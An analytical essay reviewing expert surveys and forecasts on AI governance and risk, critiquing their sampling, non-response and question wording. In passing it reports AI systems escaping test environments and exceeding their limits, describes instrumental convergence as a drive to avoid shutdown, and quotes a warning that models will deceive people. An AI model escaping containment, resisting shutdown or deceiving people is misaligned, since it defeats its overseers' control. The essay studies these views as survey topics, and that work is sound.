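Respondents rated each event separately, so they never chose a most likely trigger, and they judged the effect of a serious accident without estimating its probability. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, incorrectly report that more than 70% of respondents called such an accident "the most likely trigger for change".

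To find the most likely trigger, one would have to multiply the chance of each event by the chance that it leads to change. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Event | Chance it happens within three years | Chance it leads to common rules if it happens | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Large protests | 60% | 20% | 12% |

In the survey results, protests are more likely than an accident to be the trigger, though an accident would have a much stronger effect. An accident could still be the most likely trigger in reality, but the survey doesn't establish that.

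A separate survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a rough idea of the missing probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median AI expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event does occur, experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though this is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. The chance of an event that meets CFR's description is presumably higher, since a "serious accident" could be much less severe.

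It is also odd that the share who expected a binding international treaty on AI to increase coherence wasn't higher, since such a treaty is nearly coherent governance by definition. Those who didn't expect this may have imagined a treaty that few countries join, or one that rival blocs answer with treaties of their own. Respondents also disagreed about the effect of an accident. Only 9% expected it to have a minimal effect on governance, which leaves up to a fifth who thought it would push countries further apart, perhaps because they would blame each other or tighten control of their own models.

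The write-ups also depart from CFR's question about how well domestic institutions in different countries would have kept pace with AI by 2035. In the full results, Brandt and Segal describe the 5% who gave a positive answer as believing that institutions "were keeping pace", although these respondents were forecasting 2035, not judging the present. Brandt and Segal also call respondents "similarly concerned" to the 74% of Americans who, in a March 2026 poll, said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Those Americans were saying they wanted more regulation, but a CFR respondent who wants less could easily expect courts and regulators to lag behind the technology.

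*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a slip of this kind. A LEAP report presented one figure as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back from 2030. The LEAP team corrected its wording after the criticism.

### Other forecasts of AI agreements

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, have estimated the probability of a US-China treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". They aren't necessarily experts on AI or diplomacy. Of the platform's two nearly identical questions, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is on whether both countries will be party to a treaty, and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is on whether both will sign one. The table also includes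 an earlier snapshot of the first question, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* provides later figures for both.

| Date of forecast | What both countries would do | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Be party to a treaty | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| January 2025 | Sign a treaty | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| July 2025 | Be party to a treaty | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | Be party to a treaty | 16% | 25% | – |
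| August 2025 | Sign a treaty | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Some gap between the two questions makes sense, because countries can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The US and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. But the forecast for signing by 2035 also fell by 19 points in about seven months. Only 19 people had contributed to the January figure, so a few new forecasters could have moved it a lot. A campaigner could quote 59% and a sceptic 25%, both from Metaculus forecasts for 2035 made in the same year.

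A more recent forecast is lower. In June 2026, a list of questions on the Metaculus page for *US restricts compute before 2026?* showed a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The deadline is earlier, and an agreement to limit development is more demanding than one to monitor it, so the lower figure isn't evidence of growing pessimism.

Participants in an older workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were also pessimistic about a treaty that included both countries. They included technical experts, policy experts and experienced forecasters, but only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers advised against treating the numbers as authoritative.

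Forecasters think governments are more likely to act without a treaty than to agree to one. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also said 50% by 2030. The higher figure is unsurprising because any one of the three could restrict a release alone, whereas a US-China treaty needs two rivals to agree. Some who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers under the AI Act. Others expected it later because companies might hold back dangerous models voluntarily, which would give governments less reason to intervene.

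Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out, though a reader who had seen only the headline forecast might reasonably think it had come true.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists of 72 nationalities from November and December 2025. Many proposals for global AI governance rely on the UN, but 71% of respondents expected it to be less influential by 2036, and 6% expected it to be more influential. This may help explain why a US-China deal was the top answer when CFR asked who would drive a framework.

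Twenty percent of the strategists expected international cooperation to grow most over the decade in technology governance, compared with 19% for climate change and 4% for nuclear non-proliferation. The question was comparative, so a respondent could choose technology governance and still expect only slightly more cooperation on it than now, and the 20% is not an estimate of the probability of an AI agreement.

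All these surveys predate the summer's main events. CFR's closed before company leaders called for a slower pace, and about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public. By September, AI was high on the agenda for the Trump-Xi meeting. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) treated a slowdown as unlikely but didn't rule it out, while Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers to expect little agreement. These are the views of a few analysts, so they can't show whether CFR's respondents have changed their minds, but they suggest that putting AI on a summit agenda wasn't enough to make specialists expect a deal.

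### How hopes and forecasts affect each other

Pessimism can lower the support that people express. Someone who thinks an international agency could never work may leave it off a list of preferences, even if they would welcome one that worked. For example, the professors who told Generation Lab that AI cannot be regulated did not count toward the support recorded for any institution.

But the effect has limits. At least some of the US security practitioners who wanted arms control on AI-enabled weapons had little confidence in international coordination. That position is reasonable if trying has few downsides and success would bring large benefits.

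The reverse influence, of hopes on forecasts, is harder to demonstrate. Wishful thinking would lead people who want a treaty to overestimate its chances. People can also skew their forecasts deliberately, for instance by calling a treaty likely in order to build momentum for it, or unlikely in order to discourage others from working on it.

In the Atlantic Council survey, 77% of respondents who expected democracy to decline further thought the UN would lose influence, but even among those who expected a democratic revival, 60% thought so. The gap is only suggestive evidence that general pessimism shaped both forecasts, because respondents could also reasonably believe that the UN depends on support from democracies and would weaken if democracy declined.

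The University College London survey found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This link is just as ambiguous, because their belief may have influenced what they wanted, or some may have wanted AGI so much that they became convinced it would arrive.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could show a random half of their respondents credible evidence that a US-China agreement was feasible, then ask everyone whether they supported one. If support was higher among those who had seen the evidence, pessimism must have been lowering it. There appears to be no such experiment on AI experts. A simpler improvement would be to copy the European Delphi study, whose panellists rated each statement for both likelihood and desirability. With one more question, CFR could have found out how many of the people who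 expect fragmented governance also want it.

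## Who is asked, who answers and who is missing

The surveys define "expert" differently, and every definition includes some people who know little about the question and excludes others who know a lot.

### Four ways to define an expert

| Definition | Used by | Who gets in | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Zhang and colleagues; Grace and colleagues; O'Donovan and colleagues | A PhD student with one paper on any AI topic | Engineers whose employers don't let them publish; lawyers and diplomats |
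| Nomination by the survey team | Schuett and colleagues | Specialists the team knows or can find | Junior people and anyone outside the team's circles |
| Membership of an institution | CFR | Business executives and retired members | Equally knowledgeable people who never joined |
| Job title | Generation Lab (professors); CivicPulse (local officials) | Anyone in the post, whatever they know about AI | People with the same knowledge in a different job |

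Publication is the easiest of these definitions to check, because anyone can rebuild a list of conference authors. The survey team also can't bias the list by leaving out people it disagrees with. But the list treats all authors alike, so someone included for a paper on image compression may be asked to judge the United Nations. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their list may underweight industry researchers who work mainly on products.

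A team that nominates its own experts can look for people who have thought about governance, but another team would almost certainly produce a different list. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some leading experts, and suggest that future surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These specialists would have been especially useful in a survey about audits and incident reports, because their industries have relied on both for decades.

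### What non-response could hide

In the 2023 survey of safety practices, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits. Another 41 people were invited but didn't answer. Support among all 92 depends on what those 41 think:

- If none of them agree, support is 50 out of 92, or 54%.
- If all of them agree, support is 91 out of 92, or 99%.

The reported 98% support for audits therefore means that between 54% and 99% of the people invited supported them, depending on the views of the other 41. Even the lowest figure is a majority. Few expert surveys can show majority support among everyone invited, though this result covers only the 92 people on the team's list.

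The same calculation works for any survey. If a share *r* of invitees respond and a share *p* of respondents agree, support among all invitees is between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*).

Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people, and 524 responded. Among respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful research before publication. If all 524 answered that question, about 309 people agreed. Support among everyone contacted could then be as low as 10% (309 out of 3,030) or as high as 93% (309 plus the 2,506 who didn't respond). Even if every respondent had agreed, support among everyone contacted could have been as low as 17%.

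These extremes are very unlikely, since they would require 2,506 researchers to all agree. But the majority for pre-publication review would disappear if fewer than about 48% of non-respondents supported it, 11 points below the figure for respondents. A gap that large is plausible, because researchers who are uninterested in publication ethics are presumably less likely to finish a survey about it.

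A margin of error doesn't account for non-response. It describes how much a result would typically vary from one random sample to another, which assumes that chance decided who answered, but recipients of these surveys chose whether to respond. The table compares the usual margin of error with the width of the range that non-response allows.

| Survey | Respondents | Margin of error | Width of the non-response range |
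|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 | ±14 points | 45 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 of 3,030 | ±4 points | 83 points |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 of 18,459 | ±2 points | 85 points |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 of 99,516 | ±1.5 points | 96 points |

(The margins assume an even split of opinion and that everyone answered the question. The one for Schuett and colleagues is only notional, because they did not draw a random sample.)

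The largest survey, with over 4,000 respondents, has the smallest margin of error but the widest non-response range, so its size is not a good reason to trust it most.

### What makes a low response rate less worrying

Only more responses can narrow the range of what is logically possible, but other evidence can show which part of the range is plausible.

**Payment** probably helps by raising the response rate and by attracting people who don't care about the subject. In AI Impacts' pilot, which had about 1,000 researchers in each group, payment clearly raised the response rate. Zhang and colleagues gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, and their response rate was about four times that of the UCL team, which paid nothing, but this is weaker evidence because the two surveys differ in other ways too. Payment also doesn't work equally well everywhere. AI Impacts' payment service barred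 some participants from receiving rewards, and in some countries it allowed only donations to charity.

**Comparing early and late respondents** relies on the idea that someone who answers only after several reminders probably resembles someone who never answers. If late respondents are less keen on regulation than early ones, non-respondents may be less keen still. None of the four surveys in the table appears to report this comparison. AI Impacts sent at least four reminders and the UCL team sent two, so both could probably make the comparison with data they already have.

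**Checks against known traits** use public information to compare respondents with people who didn't respond. Zhang and colleagues found that 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men, so differences in response rates by gender can hardly have distorted their results. The AI Impacts team found larger gaps. The share of women among respondents was 66% of their share among non-respondents, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

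Under-representing a group skews a survey's results only if that group has different opinions. Industry researchers were under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, but they and academics gave the same median probability of human extinction from AI, 5%. Highly cited researchers were also under-represented, but they were about as worried as everyone else. Respondents with a first degree from Asia, however, gave a median of 10%, twice that of those educated in Europe or North America, so having too few of them may have made researchers look slightly less worried than they are. The paper doesn't appear to give a similar breakdown for the question about the pace of AI progress.

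**Weighting** counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Zhang and colleagues weighted their figures for the US public, but a survey of AI researchers is harder to weight because there is no census of them. Weighting may also change the results very little. Suppose industry researchers are 23% of invitees but 15% of respondents, and 20% of them want slower progress, compared with 38% of academics. Weighting would lower overall support for slower progress from 35% to 34%.

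Weighting and trait checks both assume that the industry researchers who answered think like the ones who didn't. If, in every group, people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, a sample could match the whole field on gender, seniority and employer and still overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting mainly people preoccupied with the subject. But the invitations linked to its earlier surveys and named some of the researchers' affiliations, so curious recipients could easily work out the topic. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would outperform humans at every task, which is decent evidence that such people did not dominate the sample.

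### Are the people who know the arguments more worried?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their beliefs and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, but Field also approached PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. The response rate was about 10%.

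Field describes two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

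Among other ideas, Field asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, a system built to prove theorems would have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computing power, because both would help it prove more theorems. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of the concept, but this misreports the result. That figure is the share who knew it "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63% had at most heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it.

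People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that we can always turn AI off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research, which would mean that people become more worried as they learn the arguments. But people who are already worried may be more likely to look for the arguments. Joining a community of safety researchers could also expose people to the vocabulary and the worry together. All three explanations could be true.

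A small experiment in the survey could help to separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This counts slightly against the idea that learning the arguments creates concern, but a few minutes' reading is very different from years of familiarity. Also, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

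Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger survey. Respondents who had thought a lot about AI's risks gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The paper notes that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. (It also has a table with a much larger gap: 71% of those who had thought more, but only 34% of those who had thought less, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. This doesn't fit the medians elsewhere in the paper, which are 5% for both groups, so it is best ignored.)

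If knowing the safety literature makes people concerned, inviting only those who know it to take a survey produces better-informed answers. But if people read the literature because they are already concerned, this selects respondents for their opinions. Schuett and colleagues invited mainly specialists in AGI safety and governance, so their results are open to both interpretations.

The choice of group can decide a survey's result. Field asked respondents to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Surveying only safety researchers would have suggested that AI experts firmly reject the statement, while surveying only academics or only industry staff would have suggested mild agreement. The safety and industry averages seem to come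 from only seven and 14 people respectively, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is very large.

### What exists from China

About 84% of CFR's respondents lived in North America, and every respondent to the US security survey was based in the United States. The UCL survey had respondents in 92 countries. About 8% of them, roughly 300 people, worked in China. But the questionnaire was available only in English, and the invitees had all published in English, so the Chinese respondents were probably more internationally connected than their colleagues.

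The closest thing to a survey of Chinese AI researchers is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. They surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields, and 76% thought strong AI was achievable, a term that covered human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence. The finding doesn't show whom the respondents would want to govern such a system.

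The 76% comes from a summary in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), which reports a separate poll of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities. The students are not experts, although some of them will probably become influential. They answered in April 2024:

- 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed.
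- 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between the US and China, and 26% thought it would.
- 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems, and 43% opposed one.

The result on cooperation is encouraging for supporters of an international agreement, but the question was about what safety requires, and a respondent could answer "cooperation" while thinking of shared research or informal talks. The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many Chinese students would say their government should regulate anything at all. When a reader asked about this, one of the survey's authors replied that none of the Chinese surveys they had looked at included such a question, and that it might be "a bit of a taboo".

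The team recruited through online forums open only to current students, so there is no list of invitees, and neither the response rate nor the range of possible non-response bias can be calculated.

An earlier poll by Zeng's centre, also summarised in the student survey, found less support for a pause. It surveyed a general Chinese sample rather than researchers. Of the respondents, 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 91% thought an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

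None of these surveys sampled Chinese officials, so people who want to know what Chinese elites think often rely on public statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares such statements from both countries. It finds that Chinese scholars and policymakers clearly acknowledge long-term security risks from advanced AI, and that an influential minority of scholars have expressed concern about existential risks.

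*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects more recent statements, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI has a clear view about the danger of superintelligence, and the title shows that it was looking for encouraging examples.

These collections are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists publicly take extreme risks seriously, but they can't show how common that opinion is. Zeng is quoted in both collections and co-wrote the survey on strong AI, so the three sources are not fully independent. Scholars may also say different things in public than they would anonymously, particularly about their own government.

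### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

In the UCL survey, 714 respondents (17%) worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of them were in China or India. The other 286 or so were spread across 45 countries, an average of about six per country. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report these respondents' views separately, and there would be too few respondents to draw conclusions about most individual countries.

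Experts in these countries might well have different priorities. Their governments have little influence over frontier AI companies, and would have a seat in a UN process but not in a US-China deal. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the public preferred international rules more strongly in South Africa, India and Brazil than in the US. If experts differ in the same way, surveys dominated by North Americans understate expert support for international rules. This is only a guess, because experts often disagree with the public, as the American trust surveys showed.

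More translations would help but wouldn't be enough, because lists of conference authors over-represent people who can afford to do research that leading conferences accept. In a country with few AI laboratories, the people who know most about AI governance may be regulators, lawyers or staff at a telecoms company, and a publication-based survey would miss nearly all of them.

### A joint survey of American and Chinese experts

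In July 2026 Finke proposed surveying AI experts in the US and China about what risks AI poses and which ways to address them are most promising. Finke expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but thinks the survey could uncover unexpected agreement within and between the two countries.

Finke's paper on how an agreement to limit AI might end devotes only one paragraph to the survey idea and gives no sampling frame or questionnaire. Finke wants to find out what evidence of safety would persuade both sides to relax the limits. To inform the wider debate on governance, the survey would also need to include questions about institutions, such as whether respondents would accept foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres.

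Translation would need care. The student survey translated "transformative AI" as the Chinese for "frontier AI" because that phrase is more common. But transformative AI usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which today's frontier models may or may not do. American and Chinese respondents could therefore appear to disagree about governance only because they had different systems in mind.

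Respondents in both countries would also need to trust that their answers were anonymous, and the team would have to select them the same way in each country. If it surveyed conference authors in Beijing and think-tank staff in Washington, a difference between the two professions could easily be mistaken for a difference between China and the United States.

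## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The same AI researchers can look alarmed or relaxed depending on how a survey words its questions. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and at least half answered 5% or more. The following summer, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. They present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive, but the two results don't conflict, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something else.

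### One researcher, two headlines

AI Impacts measured how likely researchers think human extinction from AI is, while UCL measured which of their worries comes first. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the next election with fake videos would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. One newspaper could count her among the researchers who fear extinction, and another among the 97% whose main worry is something else.

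This explanation may seem too simple. A 5% chance of extinction means about 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who took their own estimate literally would probably name extinction as their main worry. Perhaps researchers worry more about harms they can already see, or perhaps many of them held the 5% estimate loosely and would have struggled to defend it. Neither survey can distinguish between these possibilities.

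A similar split appeared within a single survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may pursue its assigned goal at the expense of things people care about. Most (58%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 40% thought it less valuable.

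Respondents can call a problem important without considering that researchers who work on it have less time for other problems. Support fell by half when respondents had to compare it with those problems. Support for international rules could easily fall in the same way if a survey team asked what governments should give up to cooperate on AI, instead of whether they should cooperate.

### Open and closed questions

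UCL also showed respondents a list of possible harms and let them tick several. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy.

The 3.4% is poor evidence that researchers are relaxed about extinction, just as the 8.8% is poor evidence that they are relaxed about misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam goes too far by answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", but also acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more researchers wrote about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

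The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted 3,718 free-text answers. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand, with Karanam as the primary coder. A first pass through a tenth of the answers produced 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into as many as three. Several categories are close neighbours of existential risk:

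| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

AI Impacts' question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so some of the answers in the last row would fit it too. The five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may be counted more than once. The total also includes remarks that aren't clearly fears of catastrophe, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI." However, 10.6% of answers were about malicious use, and Karanam notes that few respondents specified what kind, so some may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. Even on a generous count, most researchers named something other than the end of humanity, which supports UCL's main finding.

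Closed lists have the opposite fault of reminding people of worries they might not have raised. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. Misinformation came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, but Grace and colleagues report that every scenario got one of those ratings from more than 30% of respondents. One of the scenarios was a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. The share who gave it one of those ratings was therefore at least roughly nine times the share of UCL's answers that were about existential risk, a fairly similar fear.

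Open questions also influence people's answers. When UCL asked people to name a worry, nearly everyone who answered named one. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them, although 54% of the sample thought AI had more benefits than risks.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts asked its extinction question in four versions to see how much the wording mattered. Everyone received the first version in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random for each person.

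| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run impact of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

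(The paper sometimes describes the last column as "greater than 10%". That can't be right for the bottom row, since a median of 10% means that no more than half the answers were above it.)

The answers in the bottom row are illogical, because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. The same thing happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. AI Impacts suggested then that the cause was either chance or the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when its description fits a familiar story. The gap reappeared in 2023 in a much larger sample, and the difference between the two means was more than twice its standard error, so chance is now an unlikely explanation.

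The question's format may explain the low mean in the top row. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas in the other versions they only estimated the probability of one disaster. Seeing good outcomes listed alongside bad ones may have reminded them that things could go other ways. But in 2022 the means for the first two versions were much closer, at 14% and 16%, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

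Changing the wording roughly doubled the mean but never took the median below 5%. This is decent evidence that a typical respondent will put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more, but poor evidence for any more precise figure.

### The criticism and the reply

Several researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.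 Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the leading conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the first version in the table. The other three didn't ask respondents to assume anything, and their means were higher. Van Erven's objection is harder to settle, but the only version that named a cause got the highest estimates. If vagueness alone were inflating the estimates, naming a cause should have lowered them. But "inability to control" AI gives little detail, and a more detailed scenario might have produced a different estimate.

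The more general complaint is that asking about extinction puts the idea into people's heads. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that half the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. Grace adds that the survey invitation was vague and that the median answer was 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

That last result is strong evidence that the headline figure didn't come from people who were already very worried. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's objection, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are probably the most likely to take a cue from the question. All four versions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show what people would have said if the question hadn't brought it up. UCL's open question comes closer to showing that.

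It is also unclear whether people who write "5%" mean it. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which the FAQ discusses, one group of college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace argues that someone with a minuscule probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and points out that many respondents gave much higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody appears to have tried the experiment on AI researchers, though it would be cheap.

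The FAQ also says it isn't clear what respondents pictured. Some mentioned catastrophes other than extinction in their written comments, so a headline about the chance of AI wiping out humanity simplifies the question respondents answered.

### Agreeing, missing options and undefined words

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Answers to two questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey may reflect this. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But when the survey presented Russell's argument for concern, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Some respondents may have gone along with both questions, although a researcher could consistently hold both views, for instance by thinking that most worried people are confused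 but Russell isn't. A survey team can check for this tendency by giving half its sample the opposite statement, such as "AI companies should not have to accept outside audits". If 90% agree with a statement and 40% agree with its opposite, much of the agreement comes from a habit of agreeing.

Removing an option can also create a majority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked US security practitioners whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Nearly half (48%) answered that it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Without the first option, the second group's share could have been anywhere from 26% to 74%.

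A "don't know" option matters most when one group uses it more than another. In the UCL survey, 47% of academics thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on someone's text or images, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier poll. However, 25% of the public had answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the academics. When those answers are excluded, the share who favour requiring permission is about 49% in both groups.

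Undefined terms make survey answers harder to interpret than most survey teams seem to expect, because even defined terms can mislead. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions are nearly the same, but the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since two careful definitions can lead to dates 69 years apart, answers to a question that leaves "AGI" undefined, as UCL's did, could refer to very different things.

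Some of that gap may be due to the order of the questions. Before estimating when machines could do all occupations, respondents had considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about jobs that are hard to automate could well have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible cause but can't separate it from the others.

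The answer also depends on whether a survey asks for a date or a probability. When AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, they put it 17 years away. When it gave them dates and asked for probabilities, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Forecasts of treaties may be just as sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations asked its experts how likely a treaty was by 2035, and they might have sounded more hopeful if it had asked when the chance of a treaty would reach 50%.

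### The date as part of the question

The same question can bring different events to mind at different times. The IST survey of US security practitioners closed in July 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents in which AI models had gone beyond their intended limits, and *Wired* reported that a Chinese model had also escaped its test environment. Anyone asked in September whether operators could restore control of an AI agent would have had real cases to think about.

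Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release that many respondents had already had to update their own predictions in the last few months. She expects that the incidents would have changed the results, but this is an informed guess because nobody has repeated the survey, and she didn't say which answers would have changed or in which direction. Respondents would probably have worried more about losing control, but they wouldn't necessarily have been more supportive of an international agreement, because an official alarmed by a failure at an American company might want stricter American testing first.

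Between AI Impacts' surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters warned about AI's dangers. In the second survey, researchers expected all occupations to be automated 48 years sooner than in the first, but they were, if anything, slightly less worried about where powerful AI would lead. The share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

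The best way to measure the effect of an event is to ask the same people the same questions again. AI Impacts did something like this in 2022, when it contacted people who had taken the 2016 and 2019 surveys. IST could do the same with its 111 respondents, and repeating even five questions would be useful.

### Rewriting a weak question

The question "Do you support international oversight of AI?" has nearly every fault described above. People who want an annual UN report and people who want inspectors with the power to switch off a data centre can both answer yes. The question mentions no drawbacks or alternatives, and "yes" is the easy answer. The questions below would be more useful. Before asking them, the survey team would define frontier AI, for example as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

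| Detail added | Question |
|---|---|
| The body | Which of these would you accept as an inspector of frontier AI developers: a new UN agency; a joint agency of the US, China and other countries with leading developers; national regulators following shared standards; none of these; don't know? Tick all that apply, then mark your first choice. |
| Its powers | Should that body be able to publish reports on developers? Demand their safety test results? Inspect their data centres? Halt a training run? (Yes, no or don't know to each.) |
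| Who is bound | Would you support or oppose inspections of data centres in your own country if [all countries with leading developers / only some of them] had accepted the same inspections? |
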